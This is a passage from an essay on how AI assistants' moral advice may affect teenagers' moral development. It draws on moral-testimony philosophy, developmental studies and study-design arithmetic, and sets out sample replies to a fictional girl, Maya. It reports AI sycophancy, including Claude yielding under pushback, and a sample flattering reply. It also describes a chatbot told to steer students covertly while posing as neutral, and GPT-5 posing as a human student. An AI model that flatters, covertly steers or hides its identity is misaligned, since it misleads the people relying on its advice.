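Hills thinks some people should practise judging for themselves, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. She compares moral judgment to drinking. Temperate people can have one glass of wine and stop, but someone who cannot stop should not try to copy them.

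The same adolescent may need to accept some moral verdicts on trust and work out others herself, depending on what is at stake. If a friend tells Maya that he is thinking of killing himself and makes her promise to keep quiet, she should trust an adult who says to break the promise, even if she can only work out later why it does not bind her. If she is wondering whether to invite an unpopular classmate to her birthday party, a mistake would do less harm, so she can reach her own view before asking anyone.

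In a review of McGrath's book *Moral Knowledge*, Phillips (2020) argues that individuals can properly rely on others' moral knowledge. He suggests that a community as a whole, not each of its members, has to test moral principles against particular judgments and revise both. Maya can therefore take many moral verdicts on trust, as long as enough other people still do this testing. If most of her generation took their verdicts from the same few assistants, she would have fewer such people to rely on.

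### How an assistant compares with older advisers

Adolescents took moral advice on trust long before AI. The table compares an AI assistant with four older sources of advice. It describes typical cases, though some parents are easier to argue with than some friends.

| Source | Accountability | Knowledge of the asker | Availability | Willingness to be argued with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Lives with the results | Has known her all her life | Most days | Varies, and may simply overrule her |
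| Friend | Could lose the friendship | Knows her and often the others involved | At school or by phone | High |
| Religious teacher | Answers to a community | May know her family and shares her faith | At set times or by arrangement | Often higher on how to apply a teaching than on the teaching itself |
| Advice column | Answers to readers and an editor | Has one letter | Answers few letters | Almost none |
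| Assistant | Its maker answers to customers and the law, but rarely for one piece of advice | Has what she types, and perhaps earlier chats | At any hour | Unlimited, but it may give in too easily |

If Maya's mother gives her bad advice about the secret, her mother will see how upset Maya is and Maya can reproach her, but an assistant's maker will probably never hear about the quarrel. Maya might still think that the assistant's approval excuses what she did. Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, tentatively proposes that anyone who receives false moral testimony also has evidence against it, so the testimony cannot justify a false belief. If so, Maya could not excuse herself by saying that her belief was justified, because she had evidence against it, such as the look on her friend's face. This seems fair for a 15-year-old but harsh for a small child who believes her parents.

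An adviser who knows Maya well can help her apply her own values. Howell gives the example of a priest who shares a person's values and has more practice at weighing them against each other. An assistant may have to guess what Maya's values are. But people who know her well often have a stake in the outcome. Her mother may never have liked the friend, and Leo may want Maya to himself. An assistant could be more impartial, like Montaigne's passing stranger, if it did not so often side with the person asking.

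Having AI advice always available helps most when a teenager has nobody else to ask. It also lets teenagers defer to it habitually, which is the concern in the argument against Gary. An advice columnist might only ever answer one of Maya's letters, so even if she accepted that verdict entirely on trust, she would still have to judge nearly everything else herself.

Arguing with a parent or a religious teacher can be risky. *Autonomy, Rationality and Religious Initiation* warns that children may find it harder to revise their beliefs rationally when their parents instil a single moral and religious system that holds the family together. A teenager who questions such a system may fear losing her family's approval, whereas she can contradict an assistant without risking anything. But she may win too easily, since Anthropic found that Claude was more often sycophantic when users pushed back.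 If Leo changes his mind, Maya can watch what he does with the next secret he hears to find out whether she convinced him or merely wore him down, but she cannot check an assistant's agreement this way.

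## Could changed answers add up to changed development?

An assistant's verdict can change Maya's mind about the secret in a minute. Moral development is far slower. In the early longitudinal studies, most teenagers rose by one stage or none in three years. The experiments on AI advice measured only quick changes, and whether these could add up to slower or faster development depends on several further steps.

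### From one answer to years of growth

An assistant could affect Maya's development by persuasion. If it often tells her that her good intentions excuse what she did, she may start to reason that way even when she isn't using it. It could also affect her through lost practice, because she no longer works problems out herself or argues about them with Leo. She would lose this practice even if the assistant's advice never changed her views.

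Either route could change development only if adolescents used AI advice often and other people didn't compensate for its effects. The effects of persuasion would also have to last and carry over to new cases.

| What must hold | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| Frequent use | Surveys support this for a minority, as about one in nine young Americans discusses feelings or personal problems with AI every week, but they do not count moral questions separately. |
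| Effects that last | Support is weak, because the one study that retested people after two weeks did not rule out that the effect had gone by then. |
| Transfer to new cases | There is almost no evidence, since the same study retested people on the scenarios they had already discussed. |
| Lost practice or lost conversations | Copying answers can reduce learning in mathematics, but nobody has measured this for moral reasoning, and most teenagers who ask AI for advice also ask people. |
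| No compensation | This is probably false for most teenagers, who still reason with family, teachers and friends, but it may be true for isolated ones. |

How long an effect lasts could matter more than how large it is at first. Suppose a weekly conversation shifts Maya's view by one unit, always in the same direction. If half of the accumulated shift fades between conversations, the total never exceeds 2 units (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If a tenth fades each week, the total approaches 10. If nothing fades, it reaches 52 after a year. Real advice would shift her view in different directions in different quarrels, although an assistant that usually takes her side would shift it fairly consistently towards "I was right".

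Heavy use seems to be confined to a small group. Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026) used data from a parental monitoring app rather than children's memories, and found that up to half of the adolescents had used a generative AI app but only a small subset used one heavily. Open Minds' *Adolescents Are Using Generative AI For Mental Health Advice* describes a 2025 US survey of people aged 12 to 21, in which 13.1 percent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 65 percent did so monthly, or about one in 12 of everyone surveyed.

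Other people could make up for much of what a teenager misses. *An Experimental and Qualitative Comparison of the Quality of Dating Advice* reports that 74 percent of adolescents turn to friends for help with romantic relationships, and 69 percent to parents. However, clinicians writing for UMass Chan Medical School cite a study in which 63 percent of the teenagers and young adults who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had not told anyone. *Young People's AI Use for Social and Emotional Purposes*, by Figueroa, Lombarde and colleagues, likewise found that most kept such use secret from parents, peers and teachers. Teenagers who hide their chatbot use may still talk about the problem itself. Maya, for example, could discuss the quarrel with Leo and never mention the assistant. But if she presents its opinion as her own, he cannot warn her that it was based only on her side of the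 story.

### Three expectations

Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and four co-authors, two of them high school students, gave reasons to expect slower growth in a 2026 article in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*. One of the two risks they identify, according to ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*, is "relational displacement", in which adolescents talk to AI in place of people and so avoid difficult conversations that would have taught them to resolve conflicts and see another person's side. Teenagers who met the researchers gave the example of seeking a chatbot's validation after an argument with a partner.

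Ha and her colleagues call the other risk "maladaptive relational learning". Because AI replies immediately and tends to approve, teenagers may come to expect the same from friends and partners. If this happened to Maya, she might think Leo was being hostile when he asked why it mattered that she had told only one person, and she might stop asking him for advice.

These arguments are supported by teenagers' accounts, not measurements of development, and the researchers call for studies of how AI affects adolescents over time. They also write about relationship skills, which only partly overlap with moral reasoning. *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness*, a theoretical paper, makes a similar case about AI companions that never disagree. It ties the risk to long-term, exclusive reliance and to how companies design current products, so it gives little reason to worry about a girl who asks an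 assistant once a month and has friends who contradict her.

Routine AI advice may cause no detectable change in moral development, because a few minutes of advice compete with a whole week of family, lessons and friends. Some moral dispositions are also fairly stable. In *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide*, Bollich, Hill and colleagues (2016) analysed Harvard students' answers to 16 dilemmas, such as whether to report a friend they catch cheating in an exam. The students answered in their first and final years, and the two sets of answers correlated at about 0.5. Those most inclined to help a friend at 18 therefore still tended to be the most inclined four years later, although on average the students moved towards helping the friend. They were all men, mostly white, and at college in the 1960s. Bollich and colleagues do not treat either choice as more mature, so the shift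 is not evidence of moral progress or decline.

Moral judgment might develop faster in a teenager who has nobody else to reason with. He has few conversations for an assistant to replace, and using one could give him a reason to put his own view into words. Ha and her colleagues accept that AI may benefit adolescents who are rural, disabled or LGBTQIA+, or who have little access to counselling. They suggest that a well-designed system could support reflection and encourage young people to talk to other people.

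Research on American college students offers a loose analogy. Pascarella and Blaich (2013), in *Lessons from the Wabash National Study of Liberal Arts Education*, report that contact with people of different backgrounds and opinions was linked to greater gains in critical thinking, mainly among students with lower admission test scores. Perhaps people who have had the least practice gain the most from a new source of practice. But the students were talking to people who could sincerely disagree with them, and the finding concerns critical thinking, not moral reasoning.

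Isolated teenagers may also be most at risk, because they have nobody to correct the assistant. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), the psychologist Anne Maheux describes preliminary evidence of a similar problem in mental health, where struggling young people seek out AI and using it may then make them worse.

All three expectations could be right about different teenagers. If ten in a hundred developed more slowly, ten developed faster by the same amount and the other 80 were unaffected, the average effect would be zero. Researchers would therefore need to decide in advance to compare teenagers who have people to confide in with those who do not. If one in ten is isolated, a study that needs 392 isolated teenagers in each group would have to recruit about 3,920 per group or seek out isolated teenagers.

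### What has moved moral reasoning scores

College suggests roughly how much a major life change can move DIT scores. The Center of Inquiry's *Wabash National Study of Liberal Arts Education* tested 3,081 students at 19 American institutions at the start of their first year, in autumn 2006, and again the following spring. Their average P score rose from 37.5 to 41.4. The standard deviation was about 15, so they gained roughly a quarter of a standard deviation in about six months. This was the largest positive change among the study's outcomes.

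The study had no comparison group of young people who did not go to college, so some of the gain may have come from growing older or taking the test twice. Scores also do not always rise with more years of education. ACT's *Do students change after four years of college?* reports moderate to high growth in moral reasoning for 62 percent of students over four years, and less growth or none for the other 38 percent. *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* reports a decline among medical students.

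The Center of Inquiry also found that academic challenge predicted growth in the P score. This category included assignments in which students had to argue for or against a view and defend their argument. Another category, which included serious conversations with students who had very different values, did not predict growth in moral reasoning. This fits poorly with the research on peer discussion, though the DIT may miss what such conversations teach about everyday conflicts. The students also chose many of these experiences themselves, so the links may not be causal.

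If demanding assignments do improve moral reasoning, an assistant could affect Maya's score more by writing her essays than by advising her about her friend. Researchers studying AI advice would then also have to record how pupils use AI for schoolwork, or they might mistake an effect of AI-written homework for an effect of the advice.

Typical DIT scores are ten points higher in senior high school than in junior high, which suggests how large an effect to look for. If the two groups are about three years apart, scores rise a little over three points a year, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations if the spread is similar to that among college students. An effect of −0.2 over one year would therefore mean that AI advice had stopped normal growth, and −0.1 would mean that it had halved that growth.

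Either would be remarkable for something most teenagers do less than once a week, if at all. Character education programmes, which are designed to change young people, have an average effect of about 0.24. For the average teenager, an effect of less than 0.1 a year in either direction seems more plausible, although it could be larger for heavy users. Small effects could also add up. An effect of 0.05 a year between the ages of 13 and 17 would total 0.2. These comparisons are rough, and nobody has measured the effect itself.

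Scores can also differ between generations for reasons unrelated to AI. PsyPost's *New study finds journalists score far lower in moral reasoning* (2019) describes a study, done before ChatGPT existed, in which 171 American journalists scored far lower on the DIT than journalists had 13 years earlier. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and adults in one occupation are a poor guide to teenagers, but the result shows why a fall in scores after 2022 would not by itself implicate AI.

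*Moral reasoning development* (Gungordu, Nabizadehchianeh and colleagues, 2024) reports DIT scores from 73,740 people tested between 2011 and 2020. Researchers could use these scores as a baseline, comparing today's pupils with people of the same age and education. But a lower average among today's pupils could also reflect other changes in teenagers' lives. The Nuffield Foundation's *Social thinning in a digital age* describes a steady decline in face-to-face contact with peers, unstructured play and youth clubs. That decline would also leave teenagers with fewer people to make up for what they lose by relying on AI.

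Comparing whole generations would also dilute the effect. If weekly AI advice changed scores by 0.2 among the one in nine who seek it and left everyone else unchanged, the average would move by about 0.02. Even with ideal samples, detecting that change would take more than 31,000 people in each generation.

### How many teenagers a study would need

An experiment could follow 13-year-olds for three years and test their moral reasoning every year. Since researchers could hardly forbid half of them to use AI for that long, they could encourage a randomly chosen half to take personal problems to another person before asking an AI assistant, and give the other half no such encouragement.

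The number of participants depends on the standardised difference, which is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. By convention, researchers often want 80 percent power, meaning that they would detect a real effect of the expected size four times out of five. They also usually accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect in either direction. A difference of 0.2 then requires about 392 people in each group. For other differences, the number is

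people per group = 392 × (0.2 / difference)²

so halving the difference quadruples the number. The table applies this to several versions of the experiment.

| True effect of changing AI use | Who changes their use | What researchers randomise | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Everyone encouraged | Individuals | 392 |
| 0.1 | Everyone encouraged | Individuals | 1,568 |
| 0.2 | 30% of those encouraged | Individuals | 4,356 |
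| 0.2 | Everyone encouraged | Schools | 2,332 |
| 0.2 | 30% of those encouraged | Schools | 25,918 |

Encouraging teenagers to change how they use AI has a smaller average effect when many of them ignore the encouragement. If only 30 in 100 change and each gains 0.2, the average gain is 0.06. Researchers can't just compare those 30 with everyone else, because teenagers who follow such advice probably differ in other ways. They can instead divide 0.06 by 0.3 to recover the effect on those who changed, but only if the encouragement worked solely by changing their use of AI. A reminder to talk to people might also lead Maya to discuss problems she would never have taken to an assistant, and researchers using this calculation would wrongly attribute that benefit to using less AI.

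Randomising whole schools adds another cost, called clustering. Pupils at one school share teachers, friends and customs, so their scores tend to be alike, and 100 pupils from one school provide less information than 100 from different schools. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample by

1 + (pupils per school − 1) × share of the variation that lies between schools

The last two rows of the table assume 100 pupils per school and an illustrative share of 5 percent, which has not been measured for moral reasoning. The multiplier is then 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, so the largest version of the experiment would need about 260 schools in each group.

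Randomising individual pupils within each school avoids most of this problem, but pupils in one group may influence those in the other. If the researchers encourage Maya and not Leo, she may start bringing her quarrels to him, which gives him more practice too. The difference between the groups would then shrink even though the encouragement had worked. And if AI affects moral development mainly by changing how much pupils across a whole school talk things over, only a comparison between schools could show it.

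Testing everyone at the start and adjusting for that score would cut the required number of people by about a quarter, if first and last scores had a correlation of 0.5, as in the Harvard study. Dropouts would probably cancel out this reduction. The Wabash study paid students $50 for each assessment, but almost a third of the 4,501 who took the first did not return six months later. At that dropout rate, an experiment that needed 4,356 people per group at the end would have to start with about 6,360.

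Ha is leading a smaller study that will follow 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for 18 months. Data from the teenagers' phones should give a much better record of what they do than a questionnaire could. But the study will measure relationships, mental health and school achievement, not moral reasoning. If the researchers split the 300 into equal groups of heavier and lighter AI users, they would have at least 80 percent power only for differences of about 0.32 standard deviations or more. Every participant also starts with a partner, so researchers can learn little from the study about teenagers who have nobody to talk to.

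### Finding a comparison group, and keeping AI out of the test

Teenagers who have never used AI are getting harder to find. In a survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health organisation, 90 percent of 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot, NPR reports. The remaining 10 percent may have unusually strict parents or no phone, and either could affect their moral development. Pupils who use a chatbot for homework don't necessarily ask it for moral advice, so some comparison between those who ask and those who don't is still possible, but personal use is growing quickly too. RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that the share of young people asking chatbots for mental health advice rose from about one in eight to about one in five in a single year.

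Researchers can still compare teenagers who use AI different amounts, ideally by varying their use at random. But if teenagers in the comparison group start using AI during the experiment, the difference in use between the groups will shrink, and so will any difference in scores. Detecting a smaller difference takes more participants, so a study that starts with enough could have too few by its third year.

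AI could also spoil the measurement. The current version of the DIT presents five fixed dilemmas and takes 30 to 45 minutes, according to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*. Pupils who take it at home could paste the dilemmas into an assistant and copy its rankings. The test's nonsense items would probably not reveal that they had done so.

A few such pupils could hide a plausible effect. Suppose AI advice has lowered a group's average score by 1.5 points, or 0.1 standard deviations, but one pupil in 20 in the group has an assistant complete the test and scores 30 points higher as a result. Those pupils raise the average by 1.5 points, which cancels out the loss.

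Supervised testing without phones would prevent this. Researchers should also interview at least some participants, because participants do not explain their reasoning in their own words on the DIT. To test transfer, they could ask pupils to judge everyday conflicts they have not discussed with an assistant and explain their reasons. The interviewer could then raise an objection, as Leo did, and record whether the pupil changes her reasoning to address it or only repeats her answer.

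## Do questions support moral growth better than verdicts?

How an assistant affects Maya's moral development probably depends on how it answers her. If she asks whether she did wrong, it could give her a verdict, which says what is right or what to do, with or without reasons. It could also use Socratic prompting, which means asking questions that lead her to state, test and revise her own view. Studies of families link faster growth in moral reasoning to parents who draw out a child's opinions, but those parents were also warm and offered reasoning of their own. There is too little research on AI to tell whether an assistant's questions would have the same effect.

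### How parents and friends talk

The developmental psychologist Lawrence Walker and his colleagues did the main work on this question. In 1991, Walker and Taylor published a study of 63 families, each with a child in first, fourth, seventh or tenth grade (aged roughly 6 to 16). The mother, father and child discussed an invented dilemma and one from the child's own life, and the researchers tested the child's moral reasoning again two years later. Reviewing the study in a handbook chapter, Killen and Smetana (2015) report that adolescents' reasoning matured more when their parents challenged it mildly and were warm and encouraging, especially when the family discussed the child's own dilemma.

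*Parenting style and the development of moral reasoning* (Walker and Hennig, 1999) draws on two studies to describe which ways of talking helped and which did not. Ballivian's blog post *Is Socrates a Good Parenting Coach?* (2016) quotes Walker and Hennig's summary, which calls the most helpful style "supportive Socratic dialogue". The table applies Walker and Hennig's descriptions to things Maya's mother might say about the secret.

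| What Maya's mother says | Kind of talk | Link with later moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "What made you tell her?" | Drawing out the child's reasons | Helpful |
| "So you thought one person couldn't do much harm?" | Checking that she has understood | Helpful |
| "It sounds like a horrible week." | Emotional support | Helpful |
| "I'd ask whose secret it was." | Offering more advanced reasoning | Helpful |
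| "I've always said gossips end up alone, and I'm right." | Insisting on her own opinion | Unhelpful |
| "That's a pathetic excuse." | Hostile criticism | Unhelpful |

The parents whose children developed fastest therefore asked questions and also shared reasoning more advanced than the child's own. An assistant that only asked questions would leave out part of what seemed to work.

Walker, Hennig and Krettenauer (2000) then compared parents with friends in *Parent and peer contexts for children's moral reasoning development*. Sixty children in late childhood or mid-adolescence each discussed a series of moral conflicts with a parent and with a friend, and the researchers followed the children's moral reasoning for four years. Both kinds of conversation predicted how fast that reasoning developed, but in different ways.

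According to Killen and Smetana, friends help each other's moral development when they challenge and criticise each other's reasoning, but similar behaviour from parents has been found to hold development back. They suggest that adolescents may take a parent's challenge as hostile or interfering. When Leo asked Maya whether it would be fine for everyone in school to tell just one person, his question made her drop a bad reason. If her mother had asked it, Maya might have heard an accusation and defended the reason instead.

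Authority probably explains part of this difference. *Children's moral reasoning with peers and parents*, a study of 4- and 6-year-olds, suggests that young children treat moral judgments as mostly non-negotiable with their mothers but negotiable with other children. Maya can argue with an assistant as freely as with Leo, because it cannot ground her or be disappointed in her. But she may think it knows far more than she does, in which case a challenge from it could end the argument. Nobody knows which effect is stronger in teenagers, and the answer would determine whether an assistant should argue with them as a friend would or hold back as a tactful parent would.

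Friends do not always challenge each other, either. Wainryb and Recchia, in *Parent–child conversations as contexts for moral development*, point out that friends may approve of what a child did to be supportive and to protect the friendship. Parents are more likely to say what they think. Wainryb and Recchia argue that this can be constructive if the child feels loved anyway, since she learns that she can do something wrong, or disagree with her parents, without losing her relationship with them.

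### Do the questions cause the growth?

Walker's studies measured children's reasoning years after the conversations, which makes them more relevant to development than an hour-long experiment. But the researchers did not choose how the parents talked, so something other than the questions may explain the children's development. Parents who ask good questions may also read more with their children or quarrel less with each other. Walker and Hennig found that parents' ego functioning, which includes how defensive or rigid they are, predicted development too, and calm, open-minded parents may both ask more questions and help their children in other ways. Thoughtful children may also get more questions because their answers are interesting.

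Training parents is a better test because researchers change how parents talk with their children. *Talking Good* (Berkowitz, 1991) reviews research on family communication in which children's moral reasoning developed faster after their parents were trained to discuss moral issues more openly. But such training changes several habits at once, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from asking questions.

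In Kruger's experiment, however, mothers' questions were almost unrelated to how well their daughters reasoned straight afterwards. Perhaps questions help only if the child goes on to question the adult's reasoning too. *Single-parent family interaction and adolescent moral development*, a master's thesis (Stephenson-Loiodice, 1991), suggests that challenge from a parent may sometimes help and that the most useful style depends on the adolescent's stage of moral reasoning. If so, the same style of answer would not suit a 12-year-old and a 17-year-old equally well.

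There is also a plausible explanation of how questions could help. Wainryb and Recchia compare talking about an experience with thinking about it alone. Private thoughts can stay jumbled, but a listener expects to hear who was involved, what happened in what order and what the speaker makes of it. Explaining all this may give a child enough distance from her guilt to examine what she did instead of avoiding the subject. They acknowledge that little systematic research has compared talking with thinking alone.

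If they are right, Maya gains something just by typing out her story, even if she only wants a verdict. The assistant could add to this by asking about a part she left out. Suppose she writes, "I told someone something my friend said and now she's being weird." The assistant could ask what the friend had said, whether the friend had asked Maya to keep it quiet, and what "weird" means. While answering, Maya might realise that her friend's reaction makes sense.

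### Two designs for a moral assistant

Philosophers were comparing these ways of answering before ChatGPT existed. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Giubilini and Savulescu proposed a system that would recommend actions. Unlike Howell's imaginary app, which gives everyone the correct answer, theirs would mainly apply the user's own values. They based it on the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts, has no stake in the outcome and is always consistent. It would work roughly like this:

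1. Maya tells the advisor which moral principles she accepts and how much each matters to her.
2. It gathers the facts that bear on her decision.
3. It works out which option fits her principles best.
4. It recommends that option, and she decides whether to follow the advice.

This design is appealing because people often fall short of standards they sincerely hold when they lack information, are in a hurry or favour themselves. Maya might value loyalty above popularity and still sometimes do the popular thing. An advisor could remind her of her own ranking without imposing someone else's.

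In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), Lara and Deckers objected that a user of such an advisor has little left to do once she has entered her values. The system does the reasoning, and she gets no better at it. Her values also go largely unexamined, which is a particular problem for a 13-year-old who is still working out what she values. Giubilini and Savulescu could answer that a surprising recommendation may make her think again. If the advisor tells Maya to report a friend for cheating and she is appalled, she may discover that honesty matters less to her than she had claimed. But she would have to reject the advice and ask herself why, and the experiments on deference suggest that many people would instead move part of the way towards it.

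Lara and Deckers proposed an assistant that would instead take part in the user's reasoning. With Maya, it could do the following:

- **Check her facts.** She says everybody already knew the secret, and it asks how she knows.
- **Clarify her terms.** It asks whether something can be a secret if nobody called it one.
- **Test her logic.** She says that good intentions excuse her, and it asks whether they would also excuse the classmate who spread the secret further.
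- **Test whether her view is a moral one.** It asks whether she is describing what is fair or only what would suit her.
- **Point out her limits.** It mentions that she is writing at one in the morning and is still angry.
- **Help her carry out her decision.** Once she has decided to apologise, it helps her plan when and how.

This assistant would ask questions, but it would also supply information and practical advice. Unlike the artificial moral advisor, it would leave Maya to reach the moral conclusion herself.

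The design also has weaknesses. It assumes that users want to examine their views, but nearly all users who treated Claude as a moral arbiter had asked for a verdict. An assistant that helps people argue better may also help them defend conclusions they reached for bad reasons. Haidt thinks most moral reasoning already does this. And Maya could reason her way to the right answer and still not care enough to act on it.

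Both papers are philosophical proposals, not reports on working systems. Whether either design would affect a teenager's moral reasoning is a question for experiments.

### An AI in the group chat

In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026) tested how an AI's manner affects a moral discussion. They asked 217 university students aged 18 to 27, recruited online, how a self-driving car should be programmed for an emergency. The car could swerve and sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, stay on course to protect the passenger, or choose at random. Each student decided alone, discussed the problem for ten minutes in a three-person text chat, and then decided alone again.

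In 31 of the groups, all three members were students. In the other 62, one member was OpenAI's GPT-5, which the researchers had instructed to pose as a student. It was supportive in some of these groups, using friendly language and looking for consensus, and contrarian in others, questioning people's ideas and raising alternatives. To make it seem human, the researchers had it reply at irregular intervals and make small language mistakes. Only about a quarter of the students who had an AI in their group spotted it.

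The researchers scored each student's moral reasoning as the share of their claims that had a reason, a qualification or both. "It should swerve" has neither. "It should swerve because ten people would live" has a reason, and "It should swerve unless the passenger is a child" has a qualification.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Students only | 0.76 |
| With a supportive AI | 0.86 |
| With a contrarian AI | 0.77 |

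Students supported or qualified about 17 of every 20 claims when their group included a supportive AI, and about 15 when it had no AI. The contrarian AI had no detectable effect on this score, though students in its groups used somewhat more language about care and harm than those in student-only groups. Conversations with either kind of AI also stayed closer to the same moral themes than student-only conversations did. This could mean that they were more focused, or that they explored less.

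The result for the supportive AI fits Walker's finding that warmth helps, but the result for the contrarian AI is harder to reconcile with his finding that friends benefit from challenging each other. Friends know each other well enough to be challenged without taking offense, whereas these students were strangers who spent ten minutes together.

The supportive AI's advantage is uncertain, since the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.18. The score is the proportion of a student's claims that are supported, so it can rise when a student makes fewer unsupported claims, even if they give no more reasons. A student who supports six claims out of ten scores 0.6, while one who supports three out of four scores 0.75. The coders also left out questions, so a student who responded to the contrarian AI with a searching question got no credit for it.

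More importantly, the benefit did not clearly outlast the chat. About one student in five changed their decision afterwards, but the kind of group they had been in did not significantly affect whether they did. It also did not affect how complex the students' written reasons were once they were alone again. Jin and colleagues claim only that the AI changed the discussion, not that anyone's moral reasoning had developed.

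The experiment also did not compare questions with verdicts. The contrarian AI came closest to Socratic questioning, but it also put forward its own views. Unlike Maya, who knows she is talking to a machine, the students thought they were talking to another student.

Trials of Socratic or dilemma-discussion chatbots with school pupils would be more informative, but they seem to be rare or nonexistent. A useful trial would give every pupil the same considerations about a dilemma. One group would get them as questions, another as a verdict with reasons, and a third would discuss the dilemma with a classmate. A few weeks later, the pupils would explain their views on a new dilemma without help. Questions may not help much, since the hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish mathematics experiment neither lowered nor raised exam scores. An assistant that asks Maya questions might likewise neither harm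 nor improve her judgment.

### Questions can steer

A question can look neutral and still push a person towards an answer. Teng and colleagues used a chatbot that shifted students' moral ratings in five-minute conversations. According to their published instructions, the chatbot had to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" while pushing the student's rating in a set direction, without ever revealing which. It also had to raise the relevant considerations "through questions and comparisons" and end each turn with a key question.

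The conversations were meant to follow a pattern many teachers would recognise. The chatbot would restate the event and ask the student to summarise it, ask for the reasons behind the rating, offer a comparison and suggest a few further points to consider. It would then sum up where it and the student agreed and differed. Only the choice of points determined whether the method pushed students to be stricter or more lenient. The chatbot would emphasise matters such as foreseeable harm, lasting consequences and alternatives the person had ignored to make students stricter, and pressure, missing information and the chance to put things right to make them more lenient.

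The same method would work on Maya. All the questions below are reasonable, but each column leads to a different conclusion about the secret.

| Questions that make her judge herself more harshly | Questions that make her judge herself more leniently |
|---|---|
| "Could you have guessed that it would spread?" | "Were the others pressing you to say something?" |
| "Will people ever forget it?" | "Could you still put things right?" |
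| "What else could you have talked about?" | "Did you know how much it mattered to her?" |

If an assistant tells Maya that she did nothing wrong, she knows its view and can disagree. She may reach the same conclusion if it asks only the questions on the right, but believe the conclusion is entirely her own. People in the first ChatGPT experiment seemed to mistake the chatbot's view for theirs even though it had stated that view openly. A sycophantic assistant could also flatter her with questions such as "Weren't you just trying to help?"

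However, Teng and colleagues did not compare questions with statements, so their study does not show that questions steer people better. They published the chatbot's instructions, but it may still have made many plain assertions in the conversations. The study does show that a chatbot can use a Socratic style without being neutral. To judge whether an assistant is steering people, one would have to look at which questions it leaves out.

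### When a question gets in the way

Some questions fail because the teenager doesn't have the information to answer them. Suppose Maya is deciding whether to tell a teacher that a classmate is being bullied online, and she wants to know whether the teacher would have to inform the classmate's parents. Asking her what she thinks would happen doesn't help, because she can't work out the answer by reflecting. She needs the school's policy, or the name of someone who can explain it. Once she has that, it is worth asking her what she owes the classmate.

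Questions can also sound like evasion. If Maya asks three times whether she did wrong and each time gets a version of "What do you think?", she may give up and ask a different assistant. She may also wrongly conclude that the assistant disapproves and is too polite to say so, or that moral questions have no better or worse answers. While preparing their experiments on sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. A teenager who hopes to hear that she is innocent could easily take a gentle question the same way.

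Good questions also take effort to answer, and Maya may not be able to make that effort at midnight, after a day of being ignored. A list of probing questions may feel like an interrogation to her. Walker's results suggest that questions should come with support, though support need not mean telling her she was right.

### A verdict as a worked example

A verdict with reasons could help someone facing an unfamiliar moral problem in the same way that a worked example, which shows every step of a solution, helps a beginner in mathematics. Educational psychologists have repeatedly found that beginners learn more from studying worked examples than from trying to solve the same problems alone, and that this advantage shrinks as they become more skilled. Ballivian, who generally favours Socratic conversation, accepts that children and adults sometimes need to see someone else reason well.

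In a worked example, the AI might tell Maya that the secret was about her friend's life, so her friend should have decided who knew it. It might add that telling even one person took that decision away from her friend, and that Maya's kind intentions make this easier to forgive but do not make it right. Maya could then try the same steps on the embarrassing photo that a classmate sends her, whereas a bare "Yes, you were wrong" would give her nothing to use next time.

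The older research on moral discussion is mixed on whether this would work. Maya might prefer an argument she could not have made herself, as the adolescents Rest studied did. But prepared arguments alone did little lasting good in the early experiments. She might also take away only the verdict, as the adults in the laptop experiment may have done.

Mathematics teachers deal with a similar problem by leaving out the last steps of an example and having the pupil complete them. With a moral problem, an assistant could explain to Maya why the secret was her friend's to share, then ask what that reason implies about the classmate who passed it on. Her answer would show whether she had understood the reason or just accepted it.

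The comparison with mathematics is limited because a moral problem often has several defensible solutions. If an assistant always approaches these problems by asking who gets hurt, a teenager may learn to overlook promises, loyalty and fairness. When thoughtful people disagree, it would help if the assistant showed her a second sensible line of reasoning and let her say which she finds stronger.

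### Which form suits which question

Questions seem most useful when Maya already knows the main facts, has started to form a view, and has time to think. Most quarrels between friends are like this. She knows far more about her friend than an assistant does, so the assistant has good reason to ask before it judges, and answering gives her practice in putting her reasons into words. The family studies support this use of questions most directly, since parents' talk seemed to help most when it concerned dilemmas from the child's own life.

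A verdict with reasons is likely to help an adolescent more than questions when the problem is new to her and she cannot see where to start. It is also better when she asks directly for the assistant's opinion, because more questions would hide a view she could otherwise criticise. She might benefit from writing down her own answer first to compare with the assistant's.

If she has talked herself into an excuse, a plain objection may work better than a gentle question, because she could answer the question with another excuse. The assistant could say that telling only one person still broke the confidence, and then ask whether she agrees. Walker's findings suggest it should do this kindly and briefly.

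When a friend is in danger, Maya needs to hear at once that she should tell an adult, even though a verdict alone does little to develop her moral reasoning.

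## How should an assistant answer a teenager's moral question?

Research on parents, friends and teachers gives some idea of which replies would help a teenager learn to make moral judgments, but we still have to rely on common sense for much of the answer. Suppose Maya types, "I told one girl something my friend told me, and now it's all round school. My friend won't talk to me. Did I do something wrong?"

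### Four replies to Maya

The assistant could simply agree with her:

> "You only told one person, and you couldn't have known she'd pass it on. I'd give your friend some space. She'll probably realise she's overreacting."

This reply is kind and may help Maya sleep. But the assistant doesn't know what Maya could have foreseen or whether her friend is overreacting, and it has guessed in Maya's favour both times. It also doesn't mention how things might look to her friend. If Maya takes the advice, she may wait for her friend to come round while her friend waits for an apology.

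It could give her a bare verdict instead:

> "Yes, you did. You should apologise to her."

This answer is quick, probably right, and sends her back to her friend. But she may struggle with the apology because she doesn't know whether she was wrong to tell anyone at all or only to tell a girl who gossips. The answer is also too confident, because the assistant never asked whether her friend had already told half the class, which could make the verdict wrong.

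A reply made up only of questions would demand more of her:

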